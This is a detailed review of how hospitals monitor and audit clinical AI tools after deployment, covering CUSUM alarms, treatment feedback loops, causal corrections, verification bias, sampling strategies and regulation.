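With 100 reviews a month and a limit of 4, the hospital would get a false alarm about once every three years and detect a doubled error rate in about a month and a half. Raising an alarm after any month with ten wrong answers would do almost as well in this example. The CUSUM chart is much faster when a tool fails badly, because it can raise an alarm before the month ends. If half the answers suddenly became wrong, the total would usually reach 4 within about 14 cases, or less than a week.

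The wait for labels adds to these times. If the label depends on whether a patient returns to hospital within 90 days, every alarm comes at least three months late.

### Getting enough labels

A hundred reviews a month is 1,200 a year, not far short of the 1,469 encounters that 30 physicians scored in Kenya. A hospital with 20 AI tools could not do that many reviews for each one.

Dolin and colleagues suggest using reviewers only when there is reason to suspect a problem. Software first compares recent inputs, such as patients' ages and test results, with earlier ones, which requires no labels. If the inputs have changed significantly, the hospital tests whether performance has fallen. If it has, the hospital identifies the patients most affected and collects more labels for them.

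This saves work, but it can miss what Dolin and colleagues call concept drift, in which the inputs stay the same while the right answer changes. For example, a new guideline might lower the recommended dose of a drug. The patients and prescriptions would look the same as before, but the tool would now approve doses that are too high. Detecting this error requires labels. Dolin and colleagues acknowledge that checking the inputs alone depends on an assumption that hospitals usually can't verify, and they present the shortage of labels as an unsolved problem.

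User feedback is cheaper to collect but less reliable. Stanford also has a chat tool that lets clinicians ask questions about a patient's record. Shah and colleagues report that only about 5% of its users rate its answers, and those who do may not be typical. Clinicians reply to the hospice screen as part of their normal work, but only about patients it has flagged, so its 81% approval is closer to a positive predictive value than to overall accuracy. They also know what the tool suggested before they reply, which may influence their answers.

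### Who pays, and who acts

*Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems* reviewed 19 frameworks for managing AI and found that 16 emphasised monitoring. Practice lags well behind this advice. Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment*, reviewed 22 studies relevant to US hospitals and concluded that hospitals underuse continuous surveillance. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a plan for surveillance after deployment, though this figure doesn't show how many hospitals monitor the tools they use. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) reports that most deployed AI systems in radiology lack robust monitoring.

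Most institutions in the interview study *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* used ad hoc methods to monitor AI. Two interviewees described occasional audits rather than continuous monitoring. An informatics chief at a large academic hospital recalled that nobody there had monitored anything about five years earlier, so the first rule was to check each tool at least once a year. A physician at another academic health system described going back to a tool at some later point to see whether it still matched its published performance.

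Most health systems don't have the staff or money for comprehensive monitoring, according to the Institute for Healthcare Improvement. Even Nigam Shah, Stanford Health Care's chief data scientist and one of the framework's developers, asked in Scientific American whether AI would be viable if it raised the cost of care by 20%. For devices that are both unpredictable and capable of causing serious harm, Paragon Health Institute, a think tank, proposes a cheaper scheme, which is to retest them periodically on existing test data and look for worrying trends in pooled registries from health systems.

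A hospital can also pay for monitoring and get nothing from it if nobody has the job of responding to alarms. IHI describes organisations that make a clinician, a data scientist and an IT specialist jointly responsible for each model. Keyes and colleagues warn that departments may still disagree about priorities and what counts as success. Shared responsibility could then delay action unless the plan states who makes the final decision.

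Marcus Schabacker, who heads the patient-safety organisation ECRI, raised the same issue at a conference in November 2026. He advised hospitals to decide, before they introduce a tool, how they will detect failures, who can take it offline and who can declare it safe to use again (Health Data Management, *ECRI says it will work with the FDA*, 2026).

### What regulators require

US regulators have so far mostly gathered ideas. In September 2025, the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI-enabled medical devices in real use, and how to detect and deal with changes over time (FDA, 2025). In August 2026, it published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI and sought views on topics including monitoring after release (FDA, 2026). The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots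 next year*, reports that the agency has put AI among its priorities for new guidance in the 2027 fiscal year.

Schabacker announced on 18 November 2026 that the FDA has also given ECRI a contract to help develop a framework for evaluating AI devices in real use. ECRI is looking for US hospitals to help build the framework, which is meant to track a device's performance over time where clinicians use it. Schabacker gave no timetable or contract value. ECRI has separately extended its network for reporting problems with medical devices to cover AI, and has begun to receive reports.

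None of these steps requires a hospital to monitor anything. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, now offers a certification in the responsible use of AI. It covers an organisation's ability to monitor the safety and performance of its tools, according to *A Conceptual Model for Ambient AI Adoption*.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to carry out surveillance after a device goes on sale. Khan and Saeed explain that Article 72 of the AI Act adds a monitoring duty for high-risk systems, which include many AI medical devices. The Act also requires these systems to log details that an auditor would need, such as model versions, outputs and the occasions when users overrode them. But its high-risk rules were originally due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, so in late 2026 manufacturers' duties still come mainly from the Medical Device Regulation.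 An amendment passed in 2026 lets the European Commission limit some of the Act's requirements where device law already gives equivalent protection.

In Great Britain, rules in force since June 2025 require manufacturers to collect and review data on how their devices perform after sale. Harvey (2026) suggests in *Sharp focus* that the UK, the EU and the US are all moving more of their oversight from approval to real-world use. He warns that this will help only if governments enforce and fund the monitoring.

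### Audits as part of monitoring

Someone who prefers one-time audits could reply that a monitor needs labelled cases, which an audit produces. A hospital could repeat a small audit every month, with the same rubric and sampling method, and plot the results on a CUSUM chart. Stanford already combines the two approaches to some extent. Shah and colleagues describe adding clinicians' new judgements to the reference sets they use to retest their tools.

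An audit that uses only old cases can miss failures on new ones. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) discusses a related problem, in which one AI system judges another's answers. Rerunning the judge on a fixed set of labelled cases can reveal that its behaviour has changed, but not whether it is still reliable for the patients now coming in, so the paper recommends that clinicians also review fresh cases. Similarly, a decision-support tool could keep a perfect score on last year's cases while failing on a drug that came into use this year.

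Spreading the reviews over the year need not cost more. Suppose a tool handles 1,000 cases a month and the hospital can afford 1,200 reviews a year. If the error rate doubles from 5% to 10% just after an annual audit, the tool will give about 600 extra wrong answers before the next one. With 100 reviews a month and a CUSUM limit of 4, the hospital would detect the change after about 80 extra wrong answers on average.

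The annual audit gives a more precise error rate for the period it covers. If reviewers find the tool wrong in 5% of 1,200 cases, the 95% confidence interval is about 3.8% to 6.4%. If they find it wrong in 5% of 100 cases, the interval is about 1.6% to 11.3%. A hospital that wants both precision and early warning can pool its monthly samples at the end of the year, as long as the tool's version and the reviewers' rubric have not changed.

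An alarm still needs investigating before anyone blames the tool, because the total on the chart would also rise if a stricter reviewer joined the panel. Where the labels are patient outcomes, it would also rise if staff acted on the tool's warnings and prevented the events it had predicted.

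## The case for causal study designs

Once clinicians act on a tool's output, a patient's recorded outcome depends on the treatment as well as the original risk, so auditors can no longer tell from the records whether the output was right. Supporters of causal designs think that measuring more often doesn't solve this problem. If a hospital switched from annual to monthly checks, the monthly figures would be misleading for the same reason.

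### A model that only seems to get worse

Suppose a tool flags 1,000 hospital patients as likely to deteriorate. Without treatment, 40% of them would deteriorate, and treatment halves a patient's risk. When the tool is new, clinicians treat only 200 of the 1,000 and choose them regardless of risk. A year later, they trust the tool and treat 800 out of a similar 1,000.

| | First year | Second year |
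|---|---|---|
| Treated patients who deteriorate | 40 of 200 | 160 of 800 |
| Untreated patients who deteriorate | 320 of 800 | 80 of 200 |
| Positive predictive value in the records | 36% | 24% |

The model has not changed, and 120 fewer patients deteriorated in the second year. But the tool appears from the records to be failing, and a hospital that relied on them might withdraw it.

*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) simulated this effect with a published model that runs on hospital records. The simulation varied how often an alert led to extra treatment and how often that treatment worked. As both approached 100%, the AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.24, although the model's predictions stayed the same. An AUROC of 0.24 is worse than random scoring, and it fell that low because treatment had prevented the outcome in the patients with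 the highest scores.

Retraining the model on the new records can make its predictions worse, because the model would then rate these patients as low risk when their risk is low only because clinicians treat them. The University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* describes a simulation on 130,000 critical care admissions in which retraining could degrade a model further. One tool can also distort the data for another. For example, a tool that prevents sepsis also prevents some deaths, which makes the records misleading for testing a model that predicts death.

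Records can also make a harmful model look good. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows this with the example of a hospital that stops giving palliative radiotherapy to cancer patients whom a model predicts will die within six months. The model uses tumour growth rate, but fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. Suppose 60% of patients with slow-growing tumours survive six months with or without radiotherapy, while 40% of those with fast-growing tumours survive with it and 20% without. If the two groups are the same size, the new policy cuts overall survival from 50% to 40%. The model's AUROC nevertheless rises from 0.60 to 0.71, because the survival gap between the groups widens.

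Van Amsterdam and colleagues also consider a hospital that used to treat everyone or no one and now uses a model to split patients into two groups. They prove that if the model is well calibrated both before and after clinicians start using it, it has changed nobody's outcome and was useless for deciding treatment.

### Potential outcomes

Statisticians use potential outcomes to describe the problem. Each patient has two, *Y*(1) with treatment and *Y*(0) without it, and the records can contain only one. If a treated patient stays well, nobody can tell from that patient's record whether the treatment was necessary.

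Let *X* be what the records say about a patient, and ŷ(*X*, *a*) the tool's yes-or-no prediction for that patient under treatment *a*. An evaluator wants to know:

P( *Y*(*a*) = *v* | ŷ(*X*, *a*) = *v* )

This is the chance that outcome *v* would occur under treatment *a*, among patients for whom the tool predicted exactly that. In the example, if *a* is "no treatment" and *v* is "deteriorates", the answer is 40%. The records instead give:

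P( *Y* = *v* | the tool predicted *v* )

Here *Y* is the outcome under whatever treatment each patient received, which gives 36% in the first year and 24% in the second.

The two quantities can differ whenever treatment changes outcomes, even if clinicians choose whom to treat without looking at the tool. The gap widens in the second year because clinicians now act on the prediction, so the prediction affects the outcome. This influence is called outcome performativity. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) writes the chance of the outcome as *p*\*(*x*, ŷ), which depends on both the patient's characteristics *x* and the prediction ŷ. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, contrast this with a weather forecast, which has no effect on whether it rains. Hospitals use prognostic models in intensive care because they hope to change the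 outcome.

Leaving the treated patients out of the calculation does not solve the problem, because clinicians do not choose whom to treat at random. Suppose the 1,000 flagged patients include 500 with a 60% risk and 500 with a 20% risk, so the average is still 40%. Clinicians treat 450 of the high-risk patients and 350 of the lower-risk patients. Of the 200 untreated patients, 30 of the 50 at high risk deteriorate, as do 30 of the 150 at lower risk. That gives a positive predictive value of 30% instead of the correct 40%.

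### Three ways to monitor a readmission model

In *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) asked how a hospital could monitor a tool despite this effect. The researchers, from the University of California, San Francisco and the FDA, imagined an algorithm that predicts a patient's risk of unplanned readmission within 30 days, both with and without a follow-up appointment. The clinician sees both predictions and decides whether to book the appointment.

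They considered three standards that the hospital could hold the algorithm to:

| Standard | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Average predictive values stay above set thresholds | Easy to interpret | Can miss a decline in one group |
| Predictive values stay above thresholds in each listed group | Can detect a decline in one group | Needs more data at the start and a correction for multiple tests |
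| Predicted risks are not too extreme for any group | Most sensitive to change | Hard to interpret, and may raise an alarm about a model that was badly calibrated from the start |

The hospital could apply each standard to ordinary records or to data from patients whose follow-up it had assigned at random. With ordinary records, the first two standards require an initial period in which the hospital learns how clinicians choose treatments. The check for extreme risks doesn't require this period because it compares each patient's outcome with the risk the algorithm gave for the option the patient received.

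Feng and colleagues then simulated 4,000 patients and changed the true risks after the 500th. They created 12 versions of this change, which differed in size, in the patients affected and in whether the risks changed with or without follow-up. They built a CUSUM chart for each method and set its limit so that no more than 10% of runs gave a false alarm. For comparison, they included a naive chart that ignored the effect of treatment.

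The naive chart was the quickest to raise an alarm when the change affected everyone, but one of the slowest in some other cases. It was quick partly because the observed positive predictive value had already dropped when clinicians started using the algorithm, before anything went wrong. A hospital using such a chart could get a false alarm about a model that was working properly. Feng and colleagues warn that an error in the opposite direction can also delay a real alarm.

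Among the methods that allowed for treatment, the check for extreme risks consistently detected changes best. Its advantage tended to be larger when the change was small or affected fewer patients. Random assignment sped up detection when the risks with follow-up changed, but slowed it when the risks without follow-up changed, because clinicians left more patients without follow-up when they were free to choose. It made little difference to the check for extreme risks, so the researchers concluded that a hospital could reasonably run that check on ordinary records.

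That conclusion depends on conditions that a real hospital may not meet. In the simulation, everything that influenced treatment was recorded, and the researchers ignored any error in estimating how clinicians choose treatments. Most tools also give a single risk rather than one for each treatment. Ansari and colleagues add that these charts detect a change but do not measure its size. They also note that an earlier method from the same group, described in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022), became less effective as clinicians trusted the model more. This is a serious weakness because greater trust also increases the distortion.

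### Correcting the figures afterwards

A common correction weights each untreated patient by one divided by the chance that a similar patient goes untreated. In the example, 10% of high-risk patients went untreated, so each of the 50 stands for ten people. Each of the 150 untreated patients at lower risk stands for 3.3. The 30 high-risk patients who deteriorated then count as 300, and the 30 lower-risk patients who deteriorated count as 100. The total is 400 in 1,000, which is the correct rate of 40%.

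The method needs two assumptions. Positivity means that every kind of patient sometimes goes untreated. If clinicians had treated all 500 high-risk patients, weighting could not have estimated what would have happened to them without treatment. Exchangeability means that treated and untreated patients with the same records would on average have had the same outcomes under the same treatment. If clinicians had spotted the high-risk patients by how they looked but had not recorded it, all 200 untreated patients would have had the same weight and the result would still have been 30%.

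Hospitals often break the first assumption deliberately. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025) note in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* that many use a fixed rule, such as offering extra help to every patient whose risk score is above 10. Weighting cannot work under such a rule. Feng and colleagues point out that a more accurate tool also makes the problem worse, because clinicians have less reason to depart from its advice. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) considered weighting for its own evaluation, but its data supported neither assumption.

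Even when both assumptions hold, weighting makes the result less precise. In the example, three-quarters of the estimated events come from 50 patients, so the 95% confidence interval extends about 7.5 percentage points either side of the estimate. If clinicians had treated nobody, it would have extended about three points either side.

Ansari and colleagues propose a different correction, which estimates how many events the tool prevented and adds them back:

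true predictive value = observed predictive value + (share of all patients whose event the tool prevented) ÷ (share of all patients flagged)

Suppose the 1,000 flagged patients came from a ward population of 10,000. In the second year, the tool led clinicians to treat an extra 8% of all patients, and treatment lowered those patients' risk by an average of 20 percentage points. The tool therefore prevented events in 1.6% of all patients. Dividing that 1.6% by the 10% of patients flagged gives 16 percentage points, and adding these to the observed 24% brings it back to 40%.

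In simulations with a million patients, the corrected figures closely followed the true ones. But the hospital needs a good estimate of the treatment's effect. If it estimated that treatment lowered risk by 15 points instead of 20, it would get 36%. Ansari and colleagues acknowledge that no test can rule out a hidden difference between treated and untreated patients that would distort this estimate.

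Ansari and colleagues also find that the negative predictive value calculated from the records needs no correction if the tool influences care only through its alerts, because patients without an alert then get the care they would have got anyway. Feng and colleagues expect this value to be too high, but they are asking what would happen if every patient received the same stated treatment. Ansari and colleagues compare with usual care, in which some patients get treatment without any prompting from the tool.

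A hospital that uses a fixed risk-score threshold to decide whom to treat can compare patients just above the threshold with patients just below it, who should be nearly alike apart from their treatment. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) develops this method, known as regression discontinuity, for models that hospitals update while using them. Updates complicate the comparison because the outcomes of earlier patients influence how the hospital treats later ones. The method also fails if clinicians can adjust the inputs to push a patient over the threshold. It estimates the effect of assigning treatment to patients near the threshold, and gives no direct evidence about patients with much higher scores.

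### Holding the output back at random

A hospital can avoid most of these assumptions by hiding the tool's output for a random group of patients. The tool still scores them, as in silent running, and their outcomes show how good the scores are. Clinicians may treat some of these patients on their own judgement, so the comparison is with usual care. The hospital must also make sure clinicians can't see the scores elsewhere.

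Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, studied how large such a group should be when the hospital uses it to update the model. If the group is too small, the updated scores will be poor, and if it is too large, more patients than necessary go without scores. They prove that with this approach the total cost can grow in proportion to *N*^(2/3) for a population of *N*, so eight times as many patients would mean only four times the cost.

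The main objection is ethical. Ansari and colleagues argue that once clinicians rely on a tool, hiding its output may put patients at risk or give them less than their fair share of care. Balcarcel and colleagues add that randomised trials are often expensive and can take years, by which time the patients and the model may have changed.

Those objections are weaker when a hospital could not have treated everyone anyway. Michigan Medicine randomly assigned 1,518 discharged patients to receive check-in phone calls or not, partly to learn whether a readmission model from Epic predicted better than the simpler score the hospital was using. The calls were already part of its normal service. The university's review board classed the trial as quality improvement, so patients did not have to give consent. Chen and colleagues point out that pausing the calls altogether would have been harder, because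 the hospital would have had to find other work for the team that made them.

Chen and colleagues also found a way to run such trials with fewer patients. The usual analysis uses only the patients who got no call, and it needed more than 1,000 patients in the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the Epic model's modest advantage. By reweighting the patients who did get a call to resemble those who didn't, they needed only about 200. Their method relies on good estimates of each patient's risk and of how much the calls helped.

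A hospital would find it much harder to justify hiding warnings of sepsis, where a few hours' delay could be fatal.

### Choosing a different label

An audit can also score the tool against something that treatment cannot alter. Chen and colleagues used 15,806 records from patients with urinary tract infections. A laboratory had tested the patients' bacteria against several antibiotics, and the results show whether each drug could have worked, including drugs the patient never took. Both potential outcomes are therefore on record, which is almost never true of deaths or readmissions.

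Reviewers can also judge the recommendation without considering what happened to the patient, as Penda's physicians did when they decided whether GPT-4o's advice was potentially harmful. Bad advice still counted as bad even when a clinician prevented an injury by ignoring it. However, the result depends on the quality of the reviewers' judgement.

### What a snapshot allows

A retrospective audit cannot randomise anyone, but several of these methods work on stored records if the hospital kept the right ones.

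| Method | Can it use a fixed snapshot? |
|---|---|
| Weighting | Yes, if the records include the reasons for treatment and some patients of every kind went untreated |
| Adding back prevented events | Yes, if the snapshot also covers a period before the tool arrived |
| Comparison around a threshold | Yes, for patients near the threshold |
| Holding output back at random | Only if the hospital was already doing so during the audited period |
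| Labels that treatment cannot alter | Yes, if the results are on file for unflagged patients too |
| Judging the recommendation | Yes, if the hospital saved the original notes |

Records of who used the tool are often missing. Yang and colleagues explain that an auditor can recalculate what the tool would have recommended, but a matching treatment doesn't prove that the clinician followed the recommendation, and neither does a log showing that it appeared on screen. Yang and colleagues want hospitals to record whether the clinician considered the output, what treatment the clinician then intended, what treatment the patient received and why any of these differed.

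Average rates of use can't replace these details. Yang and colleagues imagine two groups of equal size for whom a model recommends treatment. The treatment lowers the risk of a bad outcome by 20 percentage points in one group and does nothing in the other. Clinicians follow 70% of the recommendations overall. If they follow 90% in the group that benefits and 50% in the other, the overall rate of bad outcomes is four percentage points lower than if they do the reverse.

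### How large the distortion is in practice

A defender of ordinary audits could reply that the distortion is often small, because it depends on how many events the tool's output prevents, and many tools prevent few. In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues tried to measure this for CHARTwatch, which has predicted deterioration on the medical wards of St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto since October 2020. They surveyed clinicians about 100 consecutive alerts and reviewed the patients' charts. The clinicians disagreed with 34 of the alerts.

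The researchers then simulated what would happen if the hospital retrained the model on records that its alerts had affected. In the scenario closest to what they had observed, an alert saved about 10% of the patients who would otherwise have had a bad outcome. Each round of retraining changed the AUROC by less than 2%, although the changes added up over time. Preventing 10% of events would lower a true predictive value of 40% to 36%, as in the first year of the example above. An error of that size could be acceptable if the auditors reported it. But the study covered one tool in one hospital, and deciding that an alert saved a patient means judging what would have happened without it.

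The problem hardly arises for some tools. If software flags a bleed on a brain scan, a radiologist can confirm the bleed from the same image months later, whatever clinicians did in the meantime. An ordinary audit then measures the right quantity, as long as the flag does not determine which scans get a reference label, which would cause verification bias.

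## Which cases and records enter the snapshot

The three views first disagree on whether the cases in a snapshot represent those the tool handles in practice. Staff have a reason to check cases the tool flagged, but seldom have one to check cases it didn't flag. If auditors score the tool only on the checked cases, they don't see most of its misses. The resulting verification bias can nearly double a tool's apparent sensitivity.

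### Errors among the unflagged cases

Suppose a tool handles 10,000 cases and flags 500. Reviewers read all 500 and find a real error in 200 of them. They also read 200 randomly chosen cases from the 9,500 unflagged ones and find four errors.

| | Cases | Reviewed | Errors found | Estimated errors in all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 500 | 500 | 200 | 200 |
| Unflagged | 9,500 | 200 | 4 | 190 |

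Among the reviewed cases, the tool flagged 200 of 204 errors, a sensitivity of 98%. But reviewers read only one in 47.5 of the unflagged cases, so each of the four errors they found there represents 47.5 errors. The tool therefore missed about 190 errors, and its sensitivity is 200 out of 390, or 51%. The same weighting raises specificity from 40% to 97%.

The general formula divides the errors found in each group by the share of that group that reviewers read:

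sensitivity = (*E*₁ ÷ *r*₁) ÷ (*E*₁ ÷ *r*₁ + *E*₀ ÷ *r*₀)

Here *E* is the number of errors found and *r* is the share of cases reviewed, with subscript 1 for flagged cases and 0 for unflagged ones. In the example, *r*₁ is 1 and *r*₀ is 200 ÷ 9,500, or about 0.021.

Almost all the uncertainty in the sensitivity estimate comes from the four errors. The 95% confidence interval for four in 200 is about 0.5% to 5%, which means between 52 and 479 missed errors and a sensitivity between 29% and 79%. Finding one more error would have moved the estimate to 46%, and finding one fewer would have moved it to 58%.

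Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, describe the same weakness in an imagined cancer-screening study of 500 people. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy anyway. The corrected sensitivity is 57% if five of those biopsies find cancer, 87% if one does, and 100% if none does. They also found a real study of self-collected swabs for cervical cancer that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, which a single missed case would have lowered to 70%.

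Even in a large snapshot, estimates corrected for missing definitive tests can be imprecise. Cronin and Vickers simulated studies of 5,000 people in which only 10% had the definitive test, mostly those with high scores. The true AUROC was 0.75, but the middle 95% of the corrected estimates ran from 0.58 to 0.86. A study of 100 people who all had the test would have been about as precise.

As with the weighting of untreated patients, the reviewed cases must resemble the unreviewed ones. A random draw ensures this, but choosing unflagged cases because they already worried a colleague does not. Arifin and Yusof (2025), in *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling*, compared several correction methods and found that their two new methods performed about as well as established ones. All of these methods assume that only the test result influenced who was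 checked, so switching from one to another will not correct a sample selected for other reasons.

Reviewers also need to judge flagged and unflagged cases by the same standard. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that using a better reference test for positive results than for negative ones inflates both sensitivity and specificity. A hospital would make this mistake if it had physicians review every flagged case but assumed that unflagged cases were fine unless the patient came back.

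### How to spend 700 reviews

The hospital in the example has read every flagged case, so it can narrow the interval for sensitivity only by reading more unflagged ones. If it read 800 instead of 200 and found errors at the same rate, the interval would shrink to about 40% to 65%. It could get part of that benefit without extra work by reading fewer flagged cases and using the time to read more unflagged ones. The table compares some ways to choose cases, with approximate 95% intervals.

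| Cases reviewed | Positive predictive value | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| All 500 flagged and 200 unflagged | 40%, known exactly | 29–79% |
| 250 flagged and 450 unflagged | 36–44% | 36–70% |
| 700 at random from all 10,000 | 24–58% | 32–71% |
| All 500 flagged and no others | 40%, known exactly | Unknown |
| Only cases that users complained about | Unknown | Unknown |

A simple random sample estimates sensitivity slightly better than the original plan, because about 665 of its 700 cases would be unflagged. But it would contain only about 35 flagged cases, too few to estimate well how often a flag is right. Stratified sampling draws separately from the flagged and unflagged cases, so the hospital can choose how many of each to include.

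*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) applies Neyman allocation, a classical rule for dividing a sample among groups, to human labels. Each group gets reviews in proportion to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of its labels. For yes-or-no labels, the standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the group's error rate. The products here are 500 × 0.49 = 245 for the flagged cases and 9,500 × 0.14 = 1,330 for the unflagged ones, so about 590 of the 700 reviews should go to unflagged cases. The rule is designed to give the most precise estimate of the overall error rate, but in this example it is also close to the best split for estimating sensitivity.

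To apply the rule, the hospital needs to know the error rates before it starts. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) calls the rule generally infeasible for monitoring, because estimating how much the labels vary in each group would take many labels. Auditors could use the tool's own scores to guess the error rates. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* found that automatic scores help when they track the real variation in people's judgements, but can otherwise leave too few labels for a group that matters. The worst case would be a tool that is confidently wrong, since its scores would direct reviewers away from its misses. *TS-Neyman* (2026), which adjusts the split between groups as labels come in, recommends setting a minimum number of reviews for every group and reporting how many each received.

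### What flags and ratings can estimate

Complaints and automatic flags are easy to collect, but a snapshot built from them can miss a lot. Lange, Mardi and colleagues (2026) show this in *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot for Parkinson's disease*, a study of jAImes, a public German chatbot that gives information mainly to patients and their relatives. Although jAImes is not a decision-support tool for clinicians, auditors of such tools face the same sampling problem.

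A separate AI model screened all 2,035 conversations from the chatbot's first 129 days and rated 1,803 as good. It flagged 212 for human review, and negative or mixed user feedback brought the total to 224. One researcher read these and passed 45 to two neurologists, who confirmed five critical failures. Three involved users who had expressed suicidal thoughts, and in one of those the chatbot offered no crisis contacts.

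The neurologists then read a random sample of 100 conversations rated good and found critical errors in four (95% confidence interval 1.6% to 9.8%). All four were factual errors about drugs, such as recommending memantine for Parkinson's disease dementia. If the same rate held across all 1,803, about 72 conversations would contain a critical error (range 29 to 177).

Lange and colleagues warn that the five and the four cannot be added to give an overall rate, because they come from different pools. The neurologists also saw every randomly sampled conversation, but saw flagged ones only if the first reviewer passed them on. The random sample gives an estimate of how often a conversation rated good was actually unsafe. The flagged sample cannot give a rate for the whole service, but it was better at finding failures in a crisis, none of which appeared in the random 100.

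Users rated only 13% of the conversations, and most of those ratings were positive. Of the 38 negative ratings, 12 came from two unusually long conversations. The number of complaints is therefore a poor measure of how common problems are. A complaint can still lead reviewers to a serious problem, as one did here after the chatbot gave false information about a clinical trial.

Clinicians rate answers even less often. In *Deployment-Centered Evaluation*, Unell, Fuentes and colleagues (2026) examined a language model that staff at an academic medical centre can question from inside a patient's record. Between September 2025 and April 2026, users gave a thumbs up or thumbs down to 1,196 of 74,729 answers (1.6%). After removing follow-up questions, incomplete entries and deliberate tests, the researchers had 878 ratings, 33% of them rejections.

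Users can reject good advice and accept bad advice, as Penda's clinicians did, so that figure is not an error rate. The people who left ratings were also not typical users. Residents (doctors in specialist training) used the system often but seldom rated it, while nurses rated it more than most. In cardiology, physicians rejected nine of ten answers and nurse practitioners rejected one of 40, so the overall rejection rate in those 50 ratings was 20%. If physicians had supplied 40 of the ratings and nurse practitioners ten, with each group's rejection rate unchanged, the overall rate would have been over 70%.

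An auditor could reweight the ratings to match each profession's share of use, but this would not correct for differences between nurses who leave ratings and nurses who don't. Unell and colleagues use the ratings more modestly, to predict whether a user will reject an answer. Their predictor uses the question, the user's role and department, and which model answered. On later ratings it had an AUROC of 0.72, good enough to help decide when to show a warning. They could test it only on answers that someone had chosen to rate.

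### Cases the tool never saw

A snapshot taken from the tool's own logs contains only the cases in which it ran. At Penda, clinicians called the tool in 47% of consultations. Feng and colleagues list ways that clinicians' choices about when to use an algorithm can bias an evaluation. Clinicians may consult it only for difficult cases, or only for patients they think it suits. They may also use it in settings it was not designed for, such as too early in a hospital stay.

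Automatic tools have a similar gap. Corbin, Maclay and colleagues (2023) point out in *DEPLOYR* that the event that triggers a model determines which patients it scores. A model that runs when a doctor signs an order for a blood test never scores patients whose doctors don't order one.

An audit limited to visits where clinicians call the tool doesn't by itself show what share of all the clinic's errors the tool catches. Suppose its sensitivity is 51% in those visits, and clinicians call it in 47% of all visits. If errors are equally common in the other visits, the tool catches only 24% of all the clinic's errors. Both figures are correct, so auditors have to state which visits each one covers.

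Selective use can also distort a comparison between cases read with and without the tool. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) made this comparison among 461,818 women in Germany in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. The AI analysed every woman's images, but radiologists saw its results only if they used a particular viewer, which they could choose for each examination. Some used it to read the examinations that the AI had tagged as normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest. The researchers had not expected this and had to change their analysis plan to address what they called "severe selection bias".

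| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled for more tests, raw figures | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalled for more tests, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Cancers detected, raw figures | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers detected, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |

Adjusting for the AI's prediction and for which radiologists read the images removed an apparent rise in recalls and more than doubled the difference in cancers detected. This adjustment was possible only because the system had saved a prediction for every woman, including those whose radiologists never saw it.

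A tool that runs only when a clinician presses a button leaves no record of what it would have advised at other visits. If the frozen version is still available, the clinic could run it on a random sample of notes from those visits and have reviewers score the results. That would show how well the tool performs on such visits, but not whether clinicians would have taken its advice. It would not help with cases the clinic had dropped to protect patients' privacy.

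### Records as they stood at the time

An audit also needs each patient's record as it stood when the tool was used. Suppose a child receives penicillin on 1 August, develops a rash and returns on 3 August, when a nurse records an allergy. If an auditor reruns the tool in October on the updated record, the tool flags the prescription and is credited with a warning it could not have given on 1 August. If the auditor instead keeps the tool's original output but shows reviewers the October record, the reviewers may count a miss that the tool could not have avoided.

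*EHR2Trace* (2026), which describes a way to organise hospital records for AI research, found that for 71.4% of events with a recorded time, the information became available only after the event. For example, staff may enter a patient's vital signs hours after measuring them and backdate the entry to the time of measurement. Anyone who reads the record later will see values that appear to have been available from that time.

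In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021) measured how much this matters for a model that predicts infection with the bacterium *Clostridioides difficile* in hospital patients. They ran the model silently at the University of Michigan for a year, then extracted the same patients' data again from the research database.

| Data given to the model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Research database, 2019–20 | 0.778 |
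| Live data, 2020–21 | 0.767 |
| Research database, same patients in 2020–21 | 0.783 |

The model's AUROC was 0.016 higher with data from the research database than with live data, a small difference that could be due to chance. When both years' data came from the research database, the AUROC was slightly higher in the second year, but comparing the live result with the previous year's would have suggested that the model was getting worse over time. Of the model's 8,070 inputs, 77% differed at least once between the live and stored data, although only 20% differed on more than 1% of patient-days. Medication histories had the largest effect. Replacing the live histories with the stored ones raised the AUROC for the first half of the study from 0.769 to 0.787.

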